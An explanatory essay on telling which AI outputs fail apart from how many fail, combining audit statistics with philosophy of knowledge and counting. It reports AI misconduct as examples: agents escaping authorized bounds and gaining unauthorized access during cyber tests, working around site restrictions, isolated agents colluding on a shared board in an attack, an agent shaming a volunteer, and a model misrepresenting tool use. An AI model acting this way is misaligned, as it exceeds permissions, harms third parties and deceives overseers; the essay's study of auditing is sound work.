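# Certifying which AI outputs fail and estimating how many fail

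## What is the difference between asking which outputs fail and asking how many?

An auditor of an AI system examines its outputs for failures, and may want to know which outputs fail or how many do. An *output* is one thing the system produced that an auditor can assess, such as a chatbot's answer or the whole record of a task carried out by an AI agent (a system that works through many steps on its own). A *failure* is an output that meets the audit's stated criterion for being harmful, wrong or out of bounds. *Identification* means saying that particular outputs fail. A *count* is the number of failures in a stated set of outputs, and the *failure rate* is the count divided by the number of outputs in that set.

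Legal work with AI has produced answers to both questions. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the researcher Charlotin lists individual court decisions in which AI-invented material turned up, usually a citation to a case that does not exist. The list had passed 2,000 decisions by November 2026, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) also cites 2025 measurements by Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools that look up documents before answering still invent things at rates of 17% to 33%. Those rates can't be used to identify which briefs contain a fake case. Charlotin's list identifies specific cases, but it can't be used to calculate what share of briefs contain a fake, because it leaves out briefs without fakes and fakes that no court noticed. Charlotin calls the full universe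 of fake citations "necessarily wider" than the list.

### From a list to a count, and back

An auditor who has a complete and correct list of the outputs that fail can also count them. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 outputs with 100 failures, the list would have 100 entries, so the failure rate would be 100 divided by 10,000, or 1%.

Suppose instead that the list has 40 entries, all real failures, and that nobody has established whether there are more. Then 40 is a lower bound, and the true count could be 40, 100 or several thousand. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, is a partial list of this sort. It describes 44 incidents in which AI agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. METR took 18 of them from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 cheating solutions and wrote up only the ones it thought most interesting. METR also says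 it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

The difference between knowing that there were at least three failures and knowing that there were exactly three became a political matter in 2026. After searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, the AI company Anthropic disclosed in July three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In a letter of September 2, the US congressman Casar (2026) asked whether the company could now affirm that these were the only ones. He also asked how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorized container, and complained that the company had left that question unanswered. A week later Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from a batch of transcripts that its first scan had missed. The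 July list was accurate about the three incidents it included, but it omitted this one.

A list of failures can also include sound outputs by mistake. If it is still sure to include every failure, its length is an upper bound on the count. If it may also miss some failures, its length is no bound at all. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) produced a list of this last kind in *Scheming in the wild*. They collected about 3.4 million posts from the social network X and used AI models to narrow them to 698 distinct incidents of "scheming" (covertly pursuing goals that users or developers do not share) or related behaviour. They accept that some of the reports may be inauthentic, and they expect that searching other platforms would turn up more incidents. The true number could be above or below 698, though people very likely post only a small part of what happens.

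A count of failures identifies which outputs fail only when none of them fail or all of them do. If 100 of 10,000 outputs fail, the number of possible lists of failing outputs has 242 digits, and the count doesn't favor any of them. A count can still show that an existing list is complete. If an auditor has a list of 100 outputs that do fail, and learns from another source that the count is 100, the auditor knows that no failures are missing from the list.

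Machine-learning researchers treat the two tasks as separate problems. Classification assigns each item to a class, and quantification estimates how common a class is. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), which describes a quantification competition, gives the example of an analyst studying opinion on Twitter, who usually wants to know what share of tweets are positive and does not care whether any particular tweet is. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) points out that a count can be right even when the labels behind it are wrong, because the errors may cancel. In the set of 10,000, someone who missed 10 of the 100 failures and mistook 10 sound outputs for failures would still arrive at the correct count of 100.

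### The running example

With 10,000 outputs to get through, auditors usually hand the first reading to a *judge*, which is the person, program or model that labels outputs as failing or not. These days it is often a language model. A *flag* is a judge's label saying that an output fails, and it may be wrong. Suppose that the judge in this example flags 90% of the failures and also, by mistake, 5% of the sound outputs. The 10,000 outputs then divide up like this:

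| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

In practice, an auditor sees only the bottom row, which shows 585 flagged outputs and 9,415 unflagged ones. The auditor is trying to find out the numbers in the rows above it. Four ratios describe the table.

- *Recall* is the share of all failures that the judge flagged: 90 of 100, or 90%.
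- The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs that the judge wrongly flagged: 495 of 9,900, or 5%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that really fail: 90 of 585, or about 15%.
- The failure rate, as before, is 100 of 10,000, or 1%.

Recall and precision both divide the same 90 outputs, recall by the number of failures and precision by the number of flagged outputs. Recall is Pr(flagged | fails), the chance that a failure is flagged, while precision is Pr(fails | flagged), the chance that a flagged output fails. The two are easy to confuse. About 85% of the judge's flags are wrong here, because there are 99 sound outputs for every failure, but someone who hears that the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags only 5% of sound outputs may well expect most of its flags to be right.

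Recall is also called sensitivity or the true positive rate, the false alarm rate is also called the false positive rate, and the failure rate is often called prevalence. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge by its true and false positive rates, and combines a small set of human labels with a much larger set of labels from the judge to estimate the failure rate of the model under test. The method does not determine whether any single output fails.

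Recall can vary greatly with the kind of failure and with what the judge sees. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested judges that look for faults in the records of AI agents. When the agent had used the wrong tool, a judge that saw only the outcome flagged 34% of the runs, while a judge that went through the steps flagged all of them. The study reports precision "at a 5% fault rate", a necessary qualification because the same judge's precision changes with how common failures are.

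The number of flagged outputs is a poor estimate of the number of failures. In the running example, 585 outputs are flagged but only 100 fail, because the 495 false alarms far outnumber the 10 misses. Better judges can also overcount, though by less. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) gives an example with 1,000 rooftops, 100 of which have solar panels. A program that correctly identifies 98% of the roofs with panels and 97% of those without reports 98 true cases and 27 false ones, for a total of 125, which is 25% too high.

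### Four claims an audit might certify

To *certify* a result is to assert it with a stated standard of evidence and a stated chance of error. Auditors who say that they have "found failures" could mean to certify any of four things:

1. This output fails.
2. Most entries on this list fail.
3. This list is complete.
4. The failure rate is about x.

The claim "this output fails" is about one output, say number 4,172 of the 10,000. The stated chance of error is the chance that the verdict on that output is wrong.

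The claim "most entries on this list fail" is about the list as a whole, and it is false for the judge's 585 flags. Suppose that human reviewers then read all 585 and keep 95, of which 88 fail. The claim is true of this shorter list, because 93% of its entries fail, but seven entries are wrong and nobody knows which. Those errors hardly matter to a developer who wants examples to learn from, but they matter a good deal if each entry names a lawyer who faces a penalty.

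A list of failures is complete if none of the outputs left off it fail. The reviewers' list of 95 outputs is missing 12 failures, because 10 were never flagged and the reviewers wrongly rejected 2 that were. A complete list can still include any number of outputs that don't fail, so a list of all 10,000 outputs would be complete but useless.

"The failure rate is about 1%" is a claim about the whole set. An auditor can support it without listing the failures, for example by reading a *random sample*, which is a group of outputs drawn with known probabilities so that the results can be projected to the whole set. The auditor also needs to state a margin of error. In a set of 10,000 outputs, a rate of 1%, give or take half a percentage point, means between 50 and 150 failures. The stated chance of error is now the chance that the true rate lies outside that range, and it doesn't apply to any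 particular output, such as number 4,172.

A list of failures can be correct without being complete, and an estimate of the failure rate can be accurate without any list. For example, if a set contains 100 failures and careful checking identifies ten of them, every entry on the list is right, but 90 failures are missing.

### Acting on an output and deciding about a system

Anyone who wants to remove, correct or make amends for a failure has to know which output failed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude did things on real websites that it should not have done, such as submitting a sensitive form or working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic says it notified each agency involved, which it could not have done if it had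 known only the failure rate. Courts also need to know which output failed. Hicks recounts how a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge based the sanction on what was in that brief, not on how often ChatGPT invents cases.

A company deciding whether to release a model, by contrast, usually wants to know how it will behave over millions of future conversations, which cannot be listed in advance. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI approaches this. OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes the last answer, and has the new model write a replacement. An AI grader then checks the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the frequency of each kind serves as a forecast of its frequency after release. No user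 received these simulated answers, so a bad one needs no correction or apology and affects the forecast only by adding to the count for its kind.

The forecasts are rough. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.67. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was far larger. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of what they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search, but the real rate was 35.2. An estimate can still inform a decision that depends on whether the failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) presents a statistical test for this when the evaluator has only an imperfect judge and has fixed the threshold beforehand.

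The two questions partly overlap. The OpenAI researchers also search their simulated answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet described, so they have to pick out particular answers before they have a category to count. One failure may also be serious enough to delay a release, whatever its rate. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and keeps other tests for that.

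Research on AI behaviour also needs both kinds of answer, sometimes from the same data. Shaffer Shane and colleagues read individual incidents to show that behaviour known from laboratory experiments also occurs outside them, which takes only one authentic case. Their highest-scoring case was an agent that published a blog post shaming a volunteer who had rejected its code change to a widely used software library. They also report that monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 in under half a year. That finding can hold even if a fair number of the 319 entries are wrong, provided that the method was about as error-prone in the first month as in the last.

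## Can someone know that particular things fail without knowing how many do?

A list of failures can be correct without being complete. A separate question is whether a person can know that each entry is correct without knowing how many failures there are. Philosophers have debated versions of this question since the 1940s, when they used a speckled hen as the example.

### The speckled hen

In 1940 the philosopher A. J. Ayer held that people who see something are directly aware of a *sense datum*, an appearance in the mind, and that they cannot be mistaken about how it appears. Gilbert Ryle raised a difficulty about someone who glances once at a hen with 48 speckles on its near side. *Is number a primary perceptual attribute?* (Burr, 2026) gives Ryle's question as "how many speckles does the datum comprise?" If the answer is 48, the viewer is directly aware of something with 48 speckles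 but can't tell that it has 48 rather than 47.

Ayer answered that the datum has no definite number of speckles until the viewer counts them. Butterworth (2008), in *Numerosity Perception*, finds this unsatisfactory and compares it to announcing a test for next week that will fall on no particular day. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who wrote about the hen in 1942, did not think the viewer had to miss any speckles. He thought the problem was that "we are unable to make a reliable judgment about what we do notice" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Certainty*, 2024).

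Fantl and Howell (2003), in *Sensations, Swatches, and Speckled Hens*, defend a position close to Chisholm's. They think that the viewer has an image with a definite number of speckles and can misjudge that number. Their main evidence is counting. People can count well or badly, so someone who counts the speckles in an image must be learning something new about it. Even if the image changes during the counting, the viewer doesn't know how many speckles the first image had, and didn't know at the time.

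A person can tell at a glance that a hen has three speckles, but not that it has 48. The philosopher Ernest Sosa, as Roark sets out his view in *Epistemic Justification without Virtue*, explains the difference with two conditions on justified belief. The belief must be safe, meaning that the person would not easily have held it without being right, and it must come from a way of forming beliefs that tends to produce safe ones. Recognising three speckles meets both conditions, but guessing 48 does not, even in a world where every hen happens to have 48 speckles. Roark objects to the second condition with the example of a man who can sometimes recognise 48 speckles at a glance, and who can tell when the ability is working. Roark thinks the man's belief is justified at those times, and that this is hard to explain on Sosa's theory. If Roark is right, only the limits of ordinary eyesight keep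 the rest of us from knowing the number at a glance.

The speckled hen is an example of knowing the particulars without the number only if the viewer sees each speckle, and philosophers disagree about whether that happens. Fred Dretske held that a careful viewer does see each one. He distinguished being aware of things from being aware of facts, so on his view someone can be aware of each of 27 speckles without being aware that there are 27. Michael Tye holds that the viewer sees all the speckles but does not see each one, which is why the viewer doesn't know the number. Nanay (2009), in *How speckled is the hen?*, thinks each of them is right about some cases. Tye's description fits a distant flock of geese, which appear as dots that nobody could follow individually. Dretske's fits better when the flock is nearer and the viewer can pick out any goose and keep an eye on it.

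Engelhardt (2014), in *Inattention and the Speckled Hen*, agrees with Tye even when the hen is seen at close range. Someone who glances at a picture full of coloured balls can say that none is dark purple, but probably can't say whether one of them is periwinkle with a turquoise outline. Engelhardt takes this to suggest that the viewer saw the collection without seeing every ball in it. He also notes that many people see the whole FedEx logo without seeing the arrow between two of its letters. These examples make it doubtful that a single glance gives knowledge of each speckle, but they give no reason to doubt that someone who has looked at the speckles one by one, without counting them, has that knowledge.

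Munton, in *Visual indeterminacy and the puzzle of the speckled hen*, rejects the puzzle's assumption that people perceive general features of a scene only through more specific ones. In Munton's view, vision often provides the general information when the specific information is lacking. Experiments on number support this. After Burr and John Ross had people stare at a dense patch of dots, a sparser patch seemed to contain far fewer dots than it did. Butterworth reports that after a patch of 400 dots, the next patch needed three times as many dots as usual to look equally numerous. No particular dot seems to vanish, so Burr concludes that the visual system estimates the total as a summary statistic without listing the dots. Joining pairs of dots with lines also makes them look fewer, because vision then treats each pair as one item and, as Gottlob Frege argued, a number depends on what one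 counts as a unit.

The hen therefore shows that someone can be aware of many things without knowing how many there are. But anyone with enough time can count the speckles because they are all visible, which isn't true of failures missing from an auditor's list.

### What it takes to know which outputs fail

Linguists have distinguished three readings of the sentence "the auditor knows which outputs fail." On the *weak* reading, which goes back to Lauri Karttunen's 1977 work, the auditor knows of each failing output that it fails. On the *strong* reading, which Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof proposed in 1982, the auditor also knows that no other outputs fail. Later authors added an *intermediate* reading, on which the auditor knows of each failing output that it fails and does not believe that any sound output fails.

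Suppose a set contains three outputs, A, B and C, and only A and B fail. Every reading of "the auditor knows which outputs fail" requires the auditor to know that A fails and that B fails, but the readings differ in what they require about C.

| Reading | What it requires about C | Lists of failures still possible for all the auditor knows | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Nothing | A and B; or A, B and C | 2 or 3 |
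| Intermediate | The auditor does not believe that C fails | A and B; or A, B and C | 2 or 3 |
| Strong | The auditor knows that C is sound | A and B | 2 |

The weak reading seems too generous, because it allows someone to know which outputs fail while wrongly believing that C fails too. The intermediate reading excludes that mistake. Groenendijk and Stokhof also wanted to exclude doubt. They would say that an auditor who has no idea whether C fails does not know which outputs fail. People are often less strict in everyday speech, and will say that a teacher knows which pupils cheated if the teacher can name every pupil who did.

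Only the strong reading guarantees that the auditor knows the count. On the intermediate reading, the auditor has no false beliefs about C but may have no belief about it at all. The same holds for the set of 10,000 outputs with 100 failures. An auditor who knows that those 100 fail and is undecided about the other 9,900 has a complete list without knowing that it is complete. For all this auditor knows, the count could be anything from 100 to 10,000.

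Habgood-Coote (2022), in *Knowing More (About Questions)*, proposes measuring a person's knowledge relative to a question by how many of its complete answers the person can rule out. On this measure, whether such an auditor knows more than someone who knows only the count depends on the question. With three outputs, the question "which fail?" has eight complete answers. Someone who knows that A and B fail can rule out six, while someone who knows only that exactly two outputs fail can rule out five. The question "how many fail?" has four complete answers, of which the first person can rule out two and the second can rule out three.

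Habgood-Coote's measure gives an odd result in the larger set. The auditor with the 100 known failures still has 2<sup>9,900</sup> possible lists to choose from, a number with 2,981 digits. For the person who knows only the count, the number of possible lists has 242 digits. By this measure, the second person knows more even about which outputs fail, despite being unable to name any of them.

### The preface paradox

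An auditor might satisfy the strong reading by examining all 10,000 outputs and learning whether each one fails. To get the count, the auditor then has to combine 10,000 separate pieces of knowledge. A paradox that the logician David Makinson published in 1965 casts doubt on that step.

In Makinson's example, an author has carefully checked every statement in a book and has good reason to believe each one. The author also knows that books checked just as carefully have usually contained mistakes, so writes in the preface that this one surely does too. These beliefs, including the one in the preface, are each reasonable, but they cannot all be true.

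The paradox challenges *multi-premise closure*, the principle that someone who knows several premises and competently deduces a conclusion from them knows the conclusion. Holliday (2012), in *Knowing What Follows*, discusses a version on which a person could, without investigating the world further, come to know anything that follows from what they already know. Ordinary counting relies on a principle of this kind when someone who knows that one output fails, and that a different output fails, concludes that at least two do.

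Suppose that an auditor certifies 100 outputs as failures, that each verdict has a 99% chance of being right, and that the errors are independent. The probability that all 100 verdicts are right is

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.366.

The probability that exactly one verdict is wrong is about 0.370, and the probability that two or more are wrong is about 0.264. By the 69th verdict, the list is slightly more likely than not to contain a mistake. For the whole list to have a 99% chance of being right, each verdict could have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong.

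These figures depend on the verdicts' errors being independent. If the only possible error were a shared misreading of the criterion, the verdicts would all be right or all be wrong together, and the whole list would be right with probability 0.99.

Suppose all 100 verdicts happen to be right and a 99% chance is enough for knowledge. Then the auditor knows of each output on the list that it fails. If multi-premise closure holds, the auditor also knows that all 100 fail, although the evidence makes this less likely than not. If it doesn't hold, the auditor may know of each output that it fails without even knowing that there are at least 100 failures.

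The philosopher Henry Kyburg, who also devised the related lottery paradox, accepted a conclusion of this second kind. He held that it can be rational to accept each of several statements without it being rational to accept that they are all true. Probability gives some support to this view. Whatever follows from a single statement is at least as probable as that statement, so deducing it adds no risk of error. When a conclusion depends on several premises, the risks that each is false can add up.

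Dretske and Robert Nozick rejected closure for a different reason, which applies even to a single premise and a known implication. In Dretske's example, a visitor to a zoo knows by looking that the animals in a pen are zebras. It follows that they are not mules painted to look like zebras, but the visitor has done nothing to rule that out. Holliday traces the conflict to fallibilism, the view that people can know things without evidence against every possible way of being wrong. Full closure seems to require that they know each of those possibilities to be false. Holliday argues for less than full closure. His argument and Dretske's depend on possibilities that the evidence leaves open, so they would apply to a short list as much as to a long one.

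Giving up multi-premise closure makes it hard to say how many known verdicts a person can combine and still have knowledge. If two independent verdicts are each 99% likely to be right, both are right with a probability of about 98%, and it would be strange to say that a person who knows each of them does not know both. Yet any limit between two and 100 looks arbitrary. Those who reject the principle can answer that they still accept combining premises and can check how much risk has built up, and that they deny only that the result is always knowledge.

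Requiring a probability higher than 99% for knowledge doesn't save the principle, because the same problem returns with a longer list at any threshold short of certainty. If knowledge requires certainty, people know very little about the world. A defender of the principle could instead say that the lucky auditor does know the whole list is right, and that people can know things that are improbable on their evidence. But that is hard to believe of someone who should bet against the list on the same evidence.

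In *Knowledge from Probability*, Goodman and Salow (2021) avoid both options. On their theory, a person knows whatever follows from what they know, and everything they know is highly probable, but what they know depends on the question being considered. For a given question, a person believes the strongest claim that covers the most probable answers and has at least a set probability, such as 99%. If one of those answers is true, the person also knows the claim.

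On this theory, if the question is whether output 4,172, one of the 100, fails, the lucky auditor knows that it does, because "yes" has a probability of 99%. If the question is instead which of the 100 verdicts are right, the most probable answer, "all of them", has a probability of only 36.6%, so the auditor's belief has to cover other answers too. The answers with up to three errors have a combined probability of 98.2%, which is slightly too low, and those with up to four reach 99.7%. The auditor therefore knows that at least 96 of the 100 outputs fail. But relative to this question, the auditor does not know of any particular output that it fails, because any of the 100 verdicts could be an error.

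Closure holds within either question, but the auditor can't carry the 100 separate answers over into the question about the whole list. Some will find it odd that a person can lose knowledge of output 4,172 by considering a broader question. Still, the theory gives a clear sense in which an auditor may know that a certain output fails when asked about that output, but know only roughly how many fail when asked about the list.

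### Knowing roughly how many

Timothy Williamson holds that knowledge requires a margin for error. Suppose a woman looks round a stadium containing 20,000 people and judges that there are at least 20,000. She is right, but she would have judged the same if there had been 19,999, and would then have been wrong. So she doesn't know that there are at least 20,000. If her margin is 2,000 either way, she can know at most that the number lies between 18,000 and 22,000. That is still knowledge of the number, even though she hasn't picked out each spectator.

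The margin also limits what she can know about her own knowledge. Many philosophers have found it plausible that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Williamson shows that this leads to trouble:

1. The woman knows that the number of spectators is not 0.
2. She knows that her eyesight can't separate neighbouring numbers. In particular, she knows that if there were 1 spectator, she would not know that the number was not 0.
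3. If she knows that she knows that the number is not 0, she can deduce that it is not 1.
4. By the same reasoning she can deduce that it is not 2, not 3 and so on, until she "knows" that it is not 20,000.

But it is 20,000, so the argument must contain a mistake. (The second step is odd for very small crowds, which people can count at a glance, but the argument can start from any number that she knows is too low.) Williamson rejects the assumption that someone who knows something also knows that they know it. Goodman and Salow contrast him with Robert Stalnaker, who keeps that assumption and so has to reject the margin. Step 3 also combines two premises, so a philosopher who rejects multi-premise closure could reject that step. Goodman and Salow's results hold on either view.

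Burr's research suggests that, over a moderate range, the smallest difference in number that people can detect by eye grows in proportion to the number. Someone who can only just tell 20 dots from 24 will only just tell 100 from about 120. People recognise up to about four items exactly, without counting.

Counting one by one is usually more exact, but it can also go wrong. In a 2005 example from Ted Warfield, a speaker counts 53 people at a talk and concludes that 100 copies of a handout will be enough. Only 52 people are there, because one person changed seats and the speaker counted them twice. Warfield thinks the speaker clearly knows that there are enough handouts, even though the speaker inferred this from a false premise.

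Ball and Blome-Tillmann, in *Counter Closure and Knowledge despite Falsehood*, agree that the speaker knows this but deny that the knowledge comes from the falsehood. They defend the converse of closure: if someone knows a conclusion and believes it solely because they competently deduced it from certain premises, then they know the premises. The speaker can't know that there are 53 people, since there aren't, so they argue that the belief about the handouts must rest on something else. The speaker knows that the count came to 53, and from this forms an explicit belief that there are exactly 53 people and a tacit belief that there are about 53. The conclusion rests on the tacit belief, which is true.

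To test this, Ball and Blome-Tillmann imagine someone who has counted the room fifteen times telling the speaker that the number is certainly not 53. The speaker would not start to worry about the handouts. They contrast this with Bill, who is packing for Toronto in March and tries to convert −5 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit. He misremembers the formula and mistypes the numbers, gets 18 degrees, and correctly concludes that he needs a winter coat. Without the typing errors, he would have got 49 degrees and left the coat at home. Bill's conclusion does rest on the false figure, and he doesn't know that he needs the coat.

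Warfield had considered replies of this sort and objected that a true belief near the false one is not enough for knowledge. Suppose someone mistakes a toy in a yard for a dog and concludes that there is an animal in the yard. There is one, a squirrel hidden behind the brush. "There is a dog or a squirrel in the yard" is true, and the evidence for a dog supports it, but nobody would say this person knows there is an animal in the yard. Ball and Blome-Tillmann answer that their account requires the person to know the nearby truth and base the conclusion on it, and that this person does neither.

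Their account depends on the tacit belief, and a defender of Warfield could say that the speaker had only the exact figure in mind and would come to believe "about 53" only after hearing of the mistake. But both sides agree that the speaker knows there are enough handouts without knowing how many people came. Similarly, an auditor who has checked a whole set of outputs and counted 101 failures when there are 100 may know that there are fewer than 150. The speaker can know there are enough handouts despite the miscount because 53 is well below 100. With only 53 handouts, the speaker would still be right that there were enough, but would not know it, because an equally careful count could have come to 53 in a room of 54.

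## What counts as one failure?

The number of failures often has no definite value until the auditor says what counts as one failure. The same misconduct by AI agents may be counted as one incident, several runs (a run is one attempt by an agent at a task) or thousands of messages.

### Frege's pack of cards

The German logician Gottlob Frege made this point about numbers in general in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884). Someone who is handed a stone and asked for its weight knows what to measure, but someone who is handed a pile of playing cards and asked for its number still has to ask whether to count cards or complete packs. One pack is also 52 cards, and *Handout for Week 3*, course notes on Frege's book, adds that it is four suits and 208 corners. The excerpts in Brandom's *Passages from Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik* include similar examples: the *Iliad* is one poem or 24 books,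 and one pair of boots is two boots.

Frege concluded that "a statement of number contains an assertion about a concept" (quoted in Kremer, 2008). "There are 52 cards here" means that 52 things fall under the concept "card in this pile". Kremer's review of an English translation of *The Foundations of Arithmetic* notes that Frege later called this the most fundamental result in the book. Frege thought that zero was perhaps the clearest case. Venus has no moons to describe, so "Venus has 0 moons" must be about the concept "moon of Venus", which nothing falls under. Similarly, an auditor who reports zero failures is saying something about the criterion for failure, namely that no output met it.

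Philosophers disagree about how much Frege's card example proves. Palle Yourgrau took it to show that the things people count can't simply be physical objects. Menzel (1988), in *Frege Numbers and the Relativity Argument*, replies that Frege was asking only whether number is a property of external things, as colour and hardness are. Menzel also points out that Frege assumes the cards and the packs are the same collection of stuff, which some recent theories of plural nouns do not. An auditor needs only the modest conclusion that nobody can count the failures in a set of records without deciding what counts as one failure.

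Frege did not think this made numbers subjective. People chose arbitrarily which stretch of water to call the North Sea, but the facts about that water don't depend on their choice. Likewise, once someone has asked for the number of cards in a full pack, the answer is 52 whoever counts them.

### Same again, or another one?

Some concepts can't be used for counting. Frege held that a concept has a finite number only if it marks off the things that fall under it and doesn't allow arbitrary division of them. "Syllable" meets this condition because part of a syllable is not a syllable, but "red" doesn't, because the parts of a red thing are usually red too. "Harmful text" is like "red", since a harmful paragraph can contain harmful sentences, which can contain harmful phrases. Harmful answers are easier to count, provided everyone agrees where an answer starts and stops.

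Counting also requires a *criterion of identity*, a way to tell whether something is the same thing as before or a different one. Philosophers call concepts that come with such a criterion *sortals*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sortals* explains that to know a region contains exactly two dogs, someone has to know that there is a dog there, that there is a second, different dog, and that any dog in the region is identical to one of those two.

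In 1962 Peter Geach argued that identity depends on the kind of thing being compared (the sortal), so one thing can be the same river as another but not the same water. W. V. Quine replied that there is only one identity relation and that people in such cases are talking about two things, a river and some water. On Geach's view, two records in an audit can be the same incident but different runs, while Quine would treat the runs as parts of one incident. Either way, the totals are one incident and two runs.

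### Four incidents and seven runs

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents involving six of the 141,006 runs it had reviewed. Its September assessment added a fourth incident and a seventh run. Three of the four incidents were single runs. The other consisted of four runs of the same test, all of which attacked the same target.

Either total may be useful. A researcher who wants to know how readily a model attacks would count runs, because the model made the attack four separate times. Someone deciding which organisations to notify would count targets. A count of affected computers would be larger still, since in one of the single-run incidents 15 systems installed a malicious package the model had uploaded. When Congressman Casar asked Anthropic how many times a model had acted outside its container, "times" could have meant any of several units.

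A failure rate needs the same unit in its numerator and denominator. Six runs out of 141,006 is about 4.3 per 100,000. Dividing the three incidents by 141,006 gives half that figure, but the result isn't a proportion because it divides incidents by runs. To give a rate for incidents, Anthropic would have to group all the harmless runs too, perhaps by test, and count the groups.

Counting failed tasks instead of failed runs can change the failure rate a good deal. Suppose the 10,000 outputs in the running example are four runs each of 2,500 tasks. The 100 failures could come from 25 tasks that failed on every run or from 100 tasks that failed once each. In both cases 1% of runs fail, but the share of tasks with at least one failure is 1% in the first case and 4% in the second. An auditor can tell the two cases apart from a list of the 100 failing runs, but not from the 1% figure alone.

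### One message board, many totals

A larger case comes from an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing agents that were meant to work in isolation, but the agents found a way to communicate on a shared message board. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives totals in several units.

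| Unit | Total |
|---|---|
| Entries on the board | 1,200,597 |
| Messages reconstructed from the agents' transcripts | about 110,000 |
| Messages on the board, not counting files | about 63,000 |
| Files identified on the board | 5,855 |
| Agents that took part in the board | about 1,200 |
| Agents that joined the attack | about 700 |

Most of the entries are fragments of files that the agents split up to post. A file took up about 179 entries on average, so files make up 87% of the board if the unit is an entry, but only about 9% if each file and each message counts once. An auditor reporting what share of the board's traffic broke some rule about files could be off by a factor of ten just because of the choice of unit.

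The figure of 110,000 came from a different method, in which a language model picked out important messages that agents had written or read. Wijk and colleagues expect that it is too high. It may count some messages twice, but they suspect that more of the excess comes from messages that agents tried to post but couldn't, for instance because they were too long. Removing duplicates requires deciding whether two records are of the same message, while dealing with failed posts requires deciding whether to count all messages written or only those posted. An auditor who wanted to know what the agents were willing to do might well prefer to count the attempts.

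Even the main text's figure of 63,000 non-file messages is uncertain, because the appendix sorts these messages into five categories that add up to 70,677, about 12% more.

Units also change when other people repeat the numbers. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that "thousands" of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The investigators' figures were roughly 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files combined.

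Counting the attack on Hugging Face as one attack also requires a criterion of identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether two flocks of birds are the same flock if most, but not all, of the birds are the same. Agents joined and left the attack over several days, and an investigator could have divided it into stages and counted each as an incident. That would have changed the number of incidents but not what any particular agent did.

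### Borderline failures

An auditor who has settled on a unit may still have a vague criterion for failure. Suppose that an output fails if it is "seriously misleading", and that of 10,000 outputs 90 clearly are, 9,870 clearly aren't, and 40 are borderline. Reasonable people could draw the line in different places among the 40, but every reasonable cut-off includes the 90. The auditor can therefore certify each of the 90 as a failure without choosing a cut-off. Depending on the cut-off, though, the count could be anything from 90 to 130, and the failure rate from 0.9% to 1.3%. The count would match the running example's 100 failures if the cut-off included ten of the 40.

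This holds on quite different theories of vagueness. Supervaluationists hold that a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise. On their view, each of the 90 fails and the count lies between 90 and 130, but no exact count is true on every acceptable way of drawing the line. Timothy Williamson thinks that vague words have sharp boundaries which nobody can locate. On his view, there is an exact count that the auditor can't know, but that is no reason to doubt that the 90 fail.

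"Clearly misleading" seems to be vague too, which would make the figure of 90 no more exact than the count. But this is less of a problem for the list. If five of the 90 turn out to be doubtful, the auditor can leave them off and certify 85. The auditor can't do the same with the count, because it has to include every failure. A claim that the list is complete has the same problem.

When some cases are borderline, auditors can also agree on how many outputs fail but disagree on which ones. Suppose one auditor cares most about how false an output is and another about how much harm it could do. Each might count 20 of the 40 borderline outputs as failures, with no overlap between their choices. Both would then report 110 failures but agree on only the 90 clear ones.

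The files on the message board are a real example. Wijk and colleagues decoded 4,489 of them. Another 1,366 groups of entries showed clear evidence of being files but were incomplete or corrupted. The investigators included these in their total of 5,855, but whether part of a file counts as a file depends on the definition, and a cut-off would settle it. They left out a further 918 groups that had no obvious sign of being files. Those groups need further investigation and may not be borderline cases, since more evidence might show that many were plainly files or plainly not.

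Anthropic's total of four incidents also depends on a severity cut-off. After widening its search to several hundred million transcripts, the company said it had found no other cases "of similar or worse severity". A lower cut-off might add more incidents, and two readers who agree that the four belong on the list could still disagree about whether another case was similar enough in severity to include.

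### Does identification need a unit too?

Identifying a failure may require units and cut-offs, just as counting failures does. Someone who says "this output fails" has already picked out an output as one thing, and many philosophers think that nobody can single out an object without a sortal concept, a concept of what kind of thing it is. On that view, Frege's question about the pile of cards arises for identification as well.

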